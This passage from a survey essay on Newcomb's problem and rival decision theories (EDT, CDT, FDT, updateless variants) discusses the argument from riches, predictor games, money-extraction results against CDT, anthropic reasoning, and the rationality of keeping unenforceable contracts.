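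This doesn't contradict Lewis's proof that followers of EDT can never expect a predictor to reward the choice that EDT calls irrational, because nobody rewards any choice in Newcomb Coin Toss. The follower of EDT loses money there because she has to protect herself from her own later decision.

She could avoid the loss by committing herself in advance to taking the box free. Wells answers that followers of CDT do better even though they cannot bind themselves either, so that inability does not explain the difference. But Meacham's evidential rule also does well here, because an agent who follows it chooses her whole strategy before seeing the light. She will then look at the light and take the box free, without having bound herself to anything. The case therefore counts against making each decision by its evidential value at the time, but not against using evidential values to choose a strategy.

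Ahmed objected in 2020 that the two players do not face the same decision at the start. One expects to follow EDT when she reaches the box and the other expects to follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen if they look at the light. Weatherson replies that this objection would also undermine the original argument from riches, because followers of EDT and CDT have different beliefs in front of Newcomb's boxes too. A follower of EDT expects to find a million, while a follower of CDT expects to find nothing.

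Ahmed could answer that these differences are not alike. In Newcomb's problem, both players agree about how likely the million is given that they take one box and given that they take both. In the first stage of Newcomb Coin Toss, they disagree about what will happen if they look at the light, since one expects to lose $2,000 and the other to gain $1,000. His objection is therefore stronger than Weatherson allows. But it treats an agent's expectation that she will follow EDT as part of her circumstances, even though EDT itself makes her pay.

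### Wealth and wealth creation

A two-boxer who complains of unequal opportunities should be able to say what equal ones would be. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2019) explores how she might do so through a conversation between two game show contestants. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has left either $1,000,000 or nothing in an opaque box, and a transparent box holds $10,000. Erica took only the opaque box and Chloe took both.

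Erica judges a choice by the average winnings of someone who faced the same decision repeatedly and always chose that way. One-boxing averages $900,000 and two-boxing $110,000. Chloe brings up an earlier round, played with transparent cups, in which a contestant named Fred found $100 in one cup and took it, leaving $10 in the other. Erica found her first cup empty and got only $10. She says Fred's winnings don't make him more rational than she is, because he had better options. In her view, two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, desires and relevant beliefs.

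Chloe thinks that Erica's comparison is unfair in a similar way, because the boxes hold far more money over a run of games in which a player always takes one box than over a run in which she always takes both. She proposes that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more over the run of games that a player making that choice should expect. By this test, one-boxing is irrational, because taking both boxes throughout a one-boxer's run would win $10,000 more in each game.

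Erica answers with a game in which a contestant must open either a black door or a white door. The predictor, who is right 80% of the time, puts $100 behind whichever door he expects the contestant to leave closed. Someone who always opens the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by opening the white door in the same games. The reverse is true of someone who always opens the white door. Both choices therefore fail Chloe's test.

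She next assesses strategies that mix the two doors. While she was deliberating, whichever door she leaned towards made the other look better, until she was evenly balanced between them. She calculates that opening each door half the time will earn her $50 on average. Erica points out that the predictor will still foresee 80% of her choices, so she will average $20. The $50 is what she would average if nobody could predict her choice.

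Chloe then suggests that a fair comparison should treat everyone as unpredictable. According to Gallow, the causal theorists Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce evaluate strategies this way. Erica tests the idea on a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expects the contestant to take Y, and nothing if he expects her to take X. The predictor is right 90% of the time.

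Chloe finds the envelopes equally attractive if she takes X seven times in eight. An unpredictable person playing against the predictions made for Chloe would win $20 on average, whichever envelope she took. But Chloe is predictable, so she wins an average of $11.25, while Erica takes Y every time and wins $20. Chloe can't say that nobody could have done better in her position, because she would have done better by always taking Y. She then gives up the familiar formulations of CDT, because each one either implies that every option is irrational or measures success by winnings that she knows she won't get.

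Her final proposal compares people by how much their choices add. She takes what a choice earns on average and subtracts what the alternative would have earned given the same predictions.

| Choice | Average winnings | The alternative would have won | Added by the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $910,000 | −$10,000 |
| Both boxes | $110,000 | $100,000 | +$10,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
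| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

On this view it is rational to choose the option that adds most, or loses least. Chloe can therefore take both boxes without having to say that both doors are irrational choices. She concludes that rational people are good at creating wealth, even if they do not end up with the most. But she has to recommend envelope X, which leaves her with half as much money as Erica on average. Erica calls this silly, and someone who cares only about money has no obvious reason to care more about how much a choice adds than about how much they end up with. The proposal lets Chloe explain consistently why she isn't rich, but only someone who already thinks like a causal theorist will accept her way of measuring success.

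### A payoff that neither theory considers

When there are only two options, Chloe's rule is the version of CDT that Gallow defends. Weatherson devised a game in which players who follow this rule end up richer than players who follow EDT. The player sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has not seen the coin hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. He has already predicted, almost perfectly, what the player would announce after heads and after tails, so he can sometimes work out the result from what she says. If the announcement tells him nothing or surprises him, he guesses at random. The player receives these payoffs.

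| | The demon guesses heads | The demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends "Up", and the demon knows this. Suppose the coin lands tails. If he predicted that the player would also say "Up" after tails, he guesses at random, and she can expect 34 from "Up" and 22 from "Down". If he predicted "Down", he takes "Up" to mean heads and "Down" to mean tails, so she gets 40 from "Up" and 44 from "Down".

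A follower of EDT expects the prediction to match her choice, so she compares 34 with 44 and says "Down". Her answers therefore reveal the coin to the demon every time, and she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Chloe's rule recommends "Up" instead, because "Up" adds 34 − 22 = 12 and "Down" adds 44 − 40 = 4. The follower of Gallow's theory always says "Up", so the demon has to guess, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

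Ahmed's objection to Newcomb Coin Toss does not apply here. Every player would have said "Up" after heads and knows that the demon expected it, so after tails followers of different theories have the same beliefs about the rest of the game. Weatherson wants to show that the argument from riches proves too much, not that EDT is false. To show this, he replaces the 400 with an unknown payoff x. Players who always say "Up" now average (108 + x)/4, which exceeds 42 only if x exceeds 60.

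The two theories disagree only about what to say after tails. By then, nobody can win x, and neither theory's advice depends on it. If average riches showed which theory was right, the correct advice after tails would depend on a prize that was available only after heads. Weatherson argues that followers of EDT can't accept this, because in EDT an act's value depends on outcomes that are still possible. Average riches instead measure which theory the player would have been better off adopting before the coin landed.

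The argument from riches fits more naturally here. A follower of UDT compares the policies before the coin lands, so she takes x into account when she decides what to say after tails. If x is 400, she always says "Up", and if it is 50, she says "Down" after tails. Weatherson accepts that his game doesn't prevent defenders of such theories from appealing to riches, though he thinks there are other reasons to reject the theories.

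### Paying for better news

Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because its followers seek good news about things they cannot change. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree but do not think Newcomb's problem shows he is right, because FDT and Meacham's rule also recommend taking one box, for reasons that have nothing to do with good news. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore constructed a case that has no mysterious predictor and in which only EDT gives the suspicious advice.

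Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin and will torture John if it landed tails. First they put him through two rounds in a cell, where a light flashes once per round. The light has a 90% chance of being green if the coin landed heads and a 10% chance if it landed tails, and otherwise it is red. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that it will certainly flash red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory after each round, and he is sure that he will make the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

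If John does not pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he pays, he may be in the second round and have rigged the light himself in the first, in which case the red flash is no evidence of how the coin landed. So given that he pays, the light is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein put the probability of torture at 86.7% if he pays. They use a version in which one flash is bright and the other dim, so that their result does not depend on disputed questions about how to reason when you don't know what time it is.

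According to EDT, John should pay the dollar if he dreads torture enough, even though paying cannot affect the coin. According to CDT and FDT, he should keep his money. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to someone with migraines who subscribes to a service that warns her a day before each attack. For an extra fee, the company will also send her random false warnings, so that each warning is less alarming. She will have the same number of migraines either way. EDT does not imply that she should start paying for the false warnings, but learning that she had paid for them in the past would be good news. John pays now because doing so is evidence that he paid before.

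People who pay the dollar are tortured exactly as often as people who do not, and they are poorer. If everyone can see this, Ahmed and Price's argument for one-boxing should also be an argument for keeping the dollar. Payers do better only if we count torture per red flash, and they improve that figure by giving themselves extra red flashes.

A follower of EDT could reply, as Ahmed did about the baseball bets, that the relevant average is the one John can foresee with the evidence he has when he chooses. That reply is less attractive here, because the payment improves the average by making the evidence worse. The tickle defence doesn't help either, because John's decision is evidence about his decision in the other round, and noticing his own desires would not remove that connection.

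Isaacs and Levinstein prefer this sort of argument to a simple count of winnings. Any sensible theory comes out best by its own standard, so they think the most damaging objection to a theory is a case in which that standard looks foolish.

### When both professors look foolish

Elga's play makes such arguments harder to rely on, because both of its professors look foolish. The one who follows CDT puts his finger in every outlet he passes and gets a shock. He has even learned that the outlets on another floor were ordinary, so he had shocked himself there for nothing.

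Elga lists three replies the professor could give. One is Joyce's, that he can only choose the milder shock. His opponents can offer a different account of which outcomes are open to him, which reopens the dispute over what a choice affects. Another reply admits that he ought to change his disposition, or perhaps find a job in another building. That may be a fair criticism of the professor, but it isn't a criticism of CDT.

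The third reply is that the devices look so much like ordinary outlets that readers react to them as if they were ordinary outlets. Opponents may answer that touching an ordinary outlet is silly because people who touch it usually get a shock and people who leave it alone don't. The same is true of the outlets in the play.

The other professor, who follows EDT, is no more reassuring. Her visitor remembers whether the machine gave him twenty shocks last week and offers to tell her. The professor puts her fingers in her ears, because after hearing either answer she would see no point in shocking him now. The machine would have foreseen that and delivered the twenty shocks. Then an administrator announces that the machine scanned the wrong brain, so the visitor must decide whether to shock the professor. She agrees that a kind and rational visitor would do it, but hopes that this one won't,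 since she already remembers whether she received twenty shocks last week.

Elga thinks that defenders of each theory must also explain why the opposite choice is tempting, but he does not conclude that both theories are wrong. The same requirement applies to the ostrich case, although that case is more one-sided than the play because refusing to pay the dollar has no comparable drawback.

### Testing theories instead of acts

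*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) suggests that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which experiment to run. A pharmacist testing a drug changes the treatment and observes the effect on the disease. A decision theorist can run a similar experiment in her imagination. If she changes only the act and keeps the prediction fixed, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. If she instead changes the theory people follow before the predictor examines them, theories that recommend one-boxing bring far more. Both results concern causes and effects, so a one-boxer does not have to accept EDT's way of calculating expected utility.

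Followers of EDT get rich in the original problem, but not when the boxes are transparent. In that case, followers of a theory that recommends leaving the thousand behind could ask them why they aren't rich. Greene therefore thinks the argument from riches supports the theory that produces the best average payout, which he calls a "success-first" theory.

He takes this approach from Schelling, who asked pairs of people to name heads or tails without consulting each other, and offered both a prize if their answers matched. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer. People who choose at random match only half the time, but most people say heads, so they match much more often. Schelling concluded that the most successful rule is the rational one, whatever its justification.

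To measure success, Greene imagines a world in which an agent's beliefs about her situation are true, then works out how people who follow each theory would do there on average. He excludes false beliefs, limited ability to calculate, and rewards or punishments for following a particular theory, because they would spoil the test. The last exclusion resembles FDT's idea of a fair problem. Greene remarks that if someone poisoned all the patients who took a flu treatment, that would not make the treatment ineffective.

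By his measure, smoking is the better choice in the smoking lesion problem. Neither the choice to smoke nor the theory behind it affects whether anyone has the lesion, so people who follow a theory against smoking only miss out on a pleasure. Paying $1 for a random coin is also the better choice when Death can predict everything else, since half of those who buy the coin survive.

The existing theories do less well by this measure than their proponents might hope. McClennen's resolute chooser gets the million only if she planned before the prediction, so she has no advantage if she first hears of the predictor afterwards. The evidential version of Meacham's rule recommends not smoking. The causal version avoids this, but its advice in Newcomb's problem depends on the probability the agent would assign, with no evidence at all, to living before the prediction. Greene finds that probability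 hard to make sense of, and thinks FDT may avoid the difficulty.

His own test starts when an agent can adopt a theory, so it cannot count the effects of a prediction made before she was born. Followers of FDT may not accept this limit. He thinks that in such cases we would be studying whatever produced the agent rather than the quality of her decisions.

Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Greene denies that the predictor rewards irrationality as such. He thinks a causal theorist should accept that rational people do worse in this problem. But he finds it odd that being rational should put some people at a disadvantage when they all have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. Parfit did not find this odd, and would have said that the second experiment shows which theory it is useful to believe. Greene's account makes the disagreement clearer, but the results of the two experiments cannot show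 which experiment measures rationality.

### How the theory reaches the predictor

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) sets out a statistical way to test decision theories. It criticises philosophers for claiming that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Its models use equations to describe how each variable depends on its causes and on chance. One variable represents the theory an agent follows, and another represents her beliefs about the world. Her beliefs matter because a theory can recommend the wrong act to someone who is mistaken about the world.

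We can apply its kind of measure to Newcomb's problem ourselves, by supposing that some outside intervention, such as education, makes everyone follow one theory. Let e be the proportion of people who would find the million if everyone followed EDT, and c the proportion if everyone followed CDT. Then

EDT: e × $1,000,000

CDT: c × $1,000,000 + $1,000

and EDT does better only if e − c is more than 0.001, the ratio of the smaller sum to the larger. If the predictor examines people after the intervention and can tell how they will choose, e is close to 1 and c is close to 0, so EDT wins easily. If he looks only at their eyes, or examined them before anyone changed their theory, e and c are equal and CDT wins by $1,000. The description "right 99% of the time" does not tell us which of these is true, because it reports how often predictions match choices among people as they are, not what would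 happen if someone changed their theory.

We therefore need to know how the predictor works. Ahmed called Newcomb's problem a science-fiction situation that no real person will ever face, and Bermúdez challenged philosophers to describe a complete and believable example. Neal responds with a version in which each participant first goes to an examination room, where the predictor may measure her height, weight and head size, and perhaps learn about her education and past. After someone fills the boxes, the participant goes to another room, where she has pen and paper and as much time to think as she needs.

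A predictor in this position could use statistical patterns among people, but the participant must not know enough about its method to work out the prediction herself. If she knew her course grades and knew that the predictor used nothing else, she would be in the position of Blue and Green. She would learn nothing more about the boxes from her choice, so even EDT would recommend taking both.

Neal argues that taking both boxes is rational with any predictor of this kind. One-boxers would be richer on average, but only because they more often have the age, grades or other features that the predictor associates with one-boxing, and leaving the $1,000 behind doesn't give anyone those features.

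We can put figures on his opposite advice for a predictor that simulates the participant's thoughts. Suppose that she considers it equally likely that she is the real participant or the simulation, and that in either case she wants the real one to be rich. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the real participant to receive a million. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is then better, by causal reasoning alone, by

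0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several of them, Neal finds that she may do best by choosing at random.

In this version, people who take one box are richer because of what they decide, so the two-boxer's complaint about unequal opportunities no longer applies. Neal recognises that some readers will think he has broken the rules of the problem, under which the prediction is already fixed when the participant chooses. A two-boxer can agree with his advice and still take both boxes whenever she is sure she is the real participant.

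## Since 2021: formal results on acting as if one had precommitted

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, constructed a problem in which, they proved, people who follow CDT in its standard form will hand over money they could have kept. These people can't defend their choice as a two-boxer who ends up poor can, by saying that they took everything they were offered.

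### A sale of two boxes

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he has no random device that she cannot predict.

Whichever box he buys, the chance that it contains $3 is only 25%, so his average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

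Walking away costs nothing, and followers of EDT and FDT do so. A follower of CDT uses the probabilities he had before he took his own act into account. Let p₁ be his probability that she predicted he would buy the first box, p₂ that she predicted the second, and p₀ that she predicted neither. Then

P(money in the first box) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in the second box) = p₀ + p₁

Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. He therefore expects a profit of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box, and buys. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

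Comparing people who face the same boxes, as two-boxers usually insist on doing, does not help them here. If a hundred buyers had each walked away from the boxes they faced, they would have been $25 better off in total. A causal theorist can correctly answer that people who walk away also make a mistake, since three in four of them leave behind two boxes with $3 in each, but those people still have their dollar.

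In an extended version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and holds the sale on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot commit himself on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. If he follows CDT, he foresees that he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20, a certain loss he could have avoided by refusing both offers.

A Dutch book is a set of deals that guarantees a loss, and some of the best-known arguments for maximising expected utility rely on the idea that a rational person is not vulnerable to one. The case mirrors Wells's coin game, in which followers of EDT pay a fee to escape their own later choice. In both cases, the later choice causes the loss. Even a follower of EDT would pay the $0.20 on Monday if he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday.

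### What a causal theorist can say

The seller can profit even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that nobody can predict people this well. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. He expects at least one box to gain him 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05 or more, while she makes on average $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.055, per sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people. Over about 2.2 million rounds, it had reportedly won 61% more than it lost.

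A buyer who lets an unpredictable coin choose his box makes at least $0.50 on average. But under CDT he never has a positive reason to toss it. He is willing to toss it only if the boxes look equally good to him, and even then he may choose in some other way. The seller could also watch him and empty both boxes if he tosses a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so a follower of CDT would buy a box without tossing it, as before.

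Defenders of CDT might say that the buyer's Monday and Tuesday choices can reasonably conflict, as an agent's choices before and after the prediction in Newcomb's problem do. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this for Newcomb's problem, because the agent can no longer influence what is in the box once the predictor has examined her. In the opt-out version, however, the prediction was made before Monday. The only change by Tuesday is that the buyer is now making the choice he could only forecast on Monday. A causal theorist could still say, as Arntzenius and colleagues said of Eve, that the buyer loses money only because he cannot bind himself. This might excuse the $0.20, but not the loss in the original sale, which involves a single choice.

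Some causal theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best by causal standards once the agent supposes that she will make it. Taking both of Newcomb's boxes passes this test. No option in the sale does, because someone who expects to buy one box would rather buy the other, and someone who expects to buy nothing would rather buy a box.

CDT could instead tell the buyer to follow the policy he would have committed himself to on Monday. He would have committed to buying nothing, which is better than paying $0.20 to opt out and get the same result. But he would still buy a box in the original sale, because he has no earlier choice there. This change can also make CDT's advice depend on trivial details. Suppose a woman decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If she must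 follow the policy she would have committed herself to just before her first decision, she takes one box, but she would take both if nobody had offered her the peppermint.

Another repair gives up precise probabilities. The buyer might consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. If he judges each purchase by the set least favourable to it, neither box seems worth $1, so he buys neither. He still takes both of Newcomb's boxes, because that is $1,000 better on every set. This repair therefore preserves two-boxing, although Oesterheld and Conitzer call their sale "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". The sale gives a causal theorist strong reason to change something, but not necessarily his view of Newcomb's problem.

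### Updating and dependence

MacDermott and colleagues separate two questions that these repairs conflate. The first is how an agent works out what depends on her choice. She can treat the choice as evidence, as a physical cause or, in FDT, as something with logical consequences wherever her decision function appears. The second is whether she updates on her observations and then picks an act, or picks a whole policy without updating, as in UDT. Combining the three answers to the first question with the two answers to the second gives six theories.

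| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, second box full | Twins' dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, agents who update on what they see take both boxes and those who don't update leave the thousand, regardless of which kind of dependence they consider. With the twins, causal agents defect and the others cooperate. Updating makes no difference in this case because the twins observe nothing before choosing.

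A causal agent moves from CDT to its updateless form by changing what she maximises:

CDT: E(U | do(act), observations)

Updateless CDT: E(U | do(policy))

Here U is the agent's utility, and "do" again means setting a variable by intervention. In MacDermott and colleagues' diagrams, the agent's policy causes the prediction, so she can count only effects, as CDT requires, and still take one box.

People who agree that only effects matter can therefore still disagree about Newcomb's boxes. They may disagree about whether the agent is choosing an act or a policy and, if she can see into the boxes, whether she should ignore what she has seen. In the case of the twins, people disagree about causation itself, because physically changing one twin's policy doesn't change the other's.

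Updateless EDT gives the same advice as FDT in all three problems. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only in cases such as the smoking lesion, which many philosophers consider badly defined. Updateless EDT also doesn't require a theory of logical consequences, which FDT needs but still lacks.

### When choosing a policy changes nothing

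An earlier theorem seems to contradict the result for updateless CDT. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2018, first appeared in 2015), Everitt, Leike and Hutter studied an agent that alternates between acting and observing over a fixed lifetime. A hidden state of the world influences both its actions and its observations. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the second box is full.

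An evidential agent's choice can depend on whether it treats only its next act as evidence or its whole policy. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. An agent that treats only its next act as evidence pays the doctor, but one that treats its whole policy as evidence does not, because its plan not to pet the kitten already suggests that it is healthy.

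For a causal agent, Everitt and colleagues proved that this distinction disappears. Whether it intervenes on its next act or on its whole future policy, the probability it gives to its next observation is

Σ P(s | history) × P(observation | s, history, next act)

where the sum runs over the hidden states s. An intervention on an act tells the agent nothing about s, and later acts cannot affect an earlier observation. The policy therefore enters the formula only through the next act it prescribes. In Newcomb's problem, this means that the policy of one-boxing and the policy of two-boxing go with the same probability of a full box, so two-boxing is better by $1,000.

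This agent still needs a contract to commit to taking one box. Everitt and colleagues offer it one that costs $300,000 to sign and a further $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, signing before the prediction raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $690,000, so it signs. It refuses if the prediction has already been made.

The two results are compatible because "policy" means something different in each. Everitt and colleagues treat a policy as a plan for future acts, and intervening on those acts does not change the contents of the box. Their agent also keeps using everything it has observed. MacDermott and colleagues make the policy a separate variable that the prediction depends on, so setting the policy changes the prediction, and their agent sets aside what she has observed. The mathematics does not determine which model someone standing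 in front of the boxes should use. A two-boxer will say it is too late for her to set whatever the predictor examined.

### Wondering where in the problem one is

Neal argued that CDT recommends one-boxing to someone who may be the predictor's simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explored how far this idea extends by looking for beliefs about the agent's location in a problem that would lead CDT to recommend the policy that is best beforehand. They defined that policy evidentially, as the one with the highest expected utility given that the agent follows it.

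Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right only 75% of the time. One-boxing is still best beforehand, at $750,000 against $251,000. Cooper and colleagues model the predictor as tossing a coin. After heads, it fills the second box at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. She could then be the real person after heads, the real person after tails, or the simulation after tails. A rule known as thirding gives each possibility a probability of one third. One-boxing is then better, by causal reasoning, by

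1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 = about $332,667

Piccione and Rubinstein had proved in 1997 that when other parts of a problem depend on the agent only through exact copies of her, CDT combined with thirding always permits the policy that is best beforehand. Roughly, when the agent does not know which decision point she is at, changing her act there has an effect proportional to that of shifting her whole policy slightly towards the new act. No slight shift improves on the best policy, so changing a single act does not help either.

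Cooper and colleagues extend this to looser kinds of dependence. In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to decide twice, with a drug that prevents her from remembering the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

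F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave this way if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and then, with probability 5/6, did what most of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations and one real Dorothea, and assign a one in seven chance to being the real one. CDT then permits her to cooperate 88% of the time, which is the best policy to choose beforehand and is worth about 2.19.

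But it also permits her to always defect, which is worth 2.08, and to cooperate 36% of the time, the worst policy of all, worth about 1.68. Each of these policies is ratifiable, since if Dorothea expects to follow it, no other act looks better to her. The theorem shows only that a follower of CDT may adopt the best policy.

It also assumes that the agent can randomise and that other people's behaviour varies smoothly with her policy, although a series of approximations can handle dependence that is continuous but not smooth. Once everyone's policy is fixed, their acts at different times must be statistically independent. In the main results, the agent also has a single policy for every decision point, whatever she sees there, so these results do not directly cover a person who can see that a box is full.

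Cooper and colleagues report that if the dependence can jump, no reasonable theory of where the agent is will always make CDT agree with the best policy. Suppose, for example, that the predictor can read the agent's exact probability of one-boxing and fills the second box if it is at least one half. Her best policy is to take one box exactly half the time, which earns $1,000,500 on average. A follower of CDT will randomise only if the two acts seem equally good to her. For that to happen, her probability of being inside the prediction, and the effect she thinks one-boxing has there, must exactly balance the $1,000 she would gain by two-boxing if she is real.

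If the first box holds $2,000 instead, the best policy is still to take one box half the time, but the same beliefs no longer make her indifferent between taking one box and taking both. The extra money gives her no reason to change her beliefs about where she is. The only beliefs that would make her indifferent at both amounts are that she is certainly not the real person and that her act makes no difference, and these are unreasonable.

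These cases show that acting as if one had precommitted cannot always be reduced to causal reasoning plus doubt about where one is. Even where the method works, Dorothea has to treat herself as probably part of her twin Theodora's reasoning, though Theodora may not be simulating anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps an agent should identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does. A causal theorist who thinks she knows which twin she is will not accept this, and will defect.

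### Keeping a contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, August 2026) returns to promises that nobody can enforce. It mainly tests how well AI agents negotiate and carry out supply contracts, but an appendix proves that keeping a contract can be rational under resolute choice, McClennen's idea of carrying out an adopted plan even when the agent would gain by departing from it.

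Their game has two stages. A customer, say, first accepts or rejects a contract. If she accepts, she keeps her side of it, and the supplier then chooses whether to keep his or exploit her. Using made-up figures, let the results be

| | Supplier | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 0 |
| Both keep the contract | 5 | 5 |
| The supplier exploits her | 8 | −3 |

The theorem assumes that both sides prefer a contract they both keep to no contract, and that the customer prefers no contract to being exploited. It also assumes that plans are transparent, so she knows the supplier's plan before she decides. She rejects the contract if he plans to exploit her, which leaves him with 0, and accepts if he plans to keep it, which gives him 5. A resolute supplier therefore plans to keep the contract, and keeps it even though he could get 8 by exploiting her once she has accepted.

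This is Parfit's hitchhiker with an infallible driver. Sajja and colleagues think transparency is reasonable when the customer has evidence of the supplier's past conduct, or when both are AI agents and one can simulate the other. The argument still holds if the customer sometimes misreads the supplier's plan. If she reads it correctly with probability a and acts on her reading, the supplier can expect 5a from keeping the contract and 8(1 − a) from exploiting her, so keeping it is better when a is above 8/13, about 62%.

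The theorem assumes that the agent is resolute. It identifies the plan such an agent would adopt, but gives the supplier no reason to carry it out once the customer has done her part. A causal theorist can accept the proof and still advise him to take the 8.

It also fails when exploitation is mild. Suppose the supplier plans to deliver slightly less than he promised, so that he gets 6 and the customer gets 2. She can predict this, but she accepts because 2 is better than nothing. A resolute supplier would therefore plan to cheat a little. This wouldn't work in the desert case if the driver insists on the full $1,000, but most contracts leave room for small breaches.

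In a second theorem, the customer can also exploit the supplier. His best plan is then to keep the contract if she does and stop performing if she does not. This deters her only if his stopping would leave her worse off than keeping the contract. It may fail if she waits until the end to breach, when he has little left to withhold. If he foresaw a late breach, he could refuse to sign, but he would do so only if the breach was large enough to make the contract worse for him than no deal.

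Sajja and colleagues conclude that smaller breaches may call for outside incentives, such as repeated dealings. Let T be what a party gets in one round by exploiting a partner who keeps the contract, R what it gets when both keep it, and P what it gets when neither does. If each party always detects a breach and stops cooperating for good afterwards, keeping the contract is best when the weight that the party gives to each following round, relative to the one before, is at least

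(T − R) / (T − P)

With the figures above, and a payoff of 0 for a round in which neither side performs, this is 3/8 for full exploitation and 1/6 for the small breach. A supplier who cares that much about future business does not need to be resolute. He keeps his word to protect that business, just as a hitchhiker pays a driver who lives next door because they will meet again.
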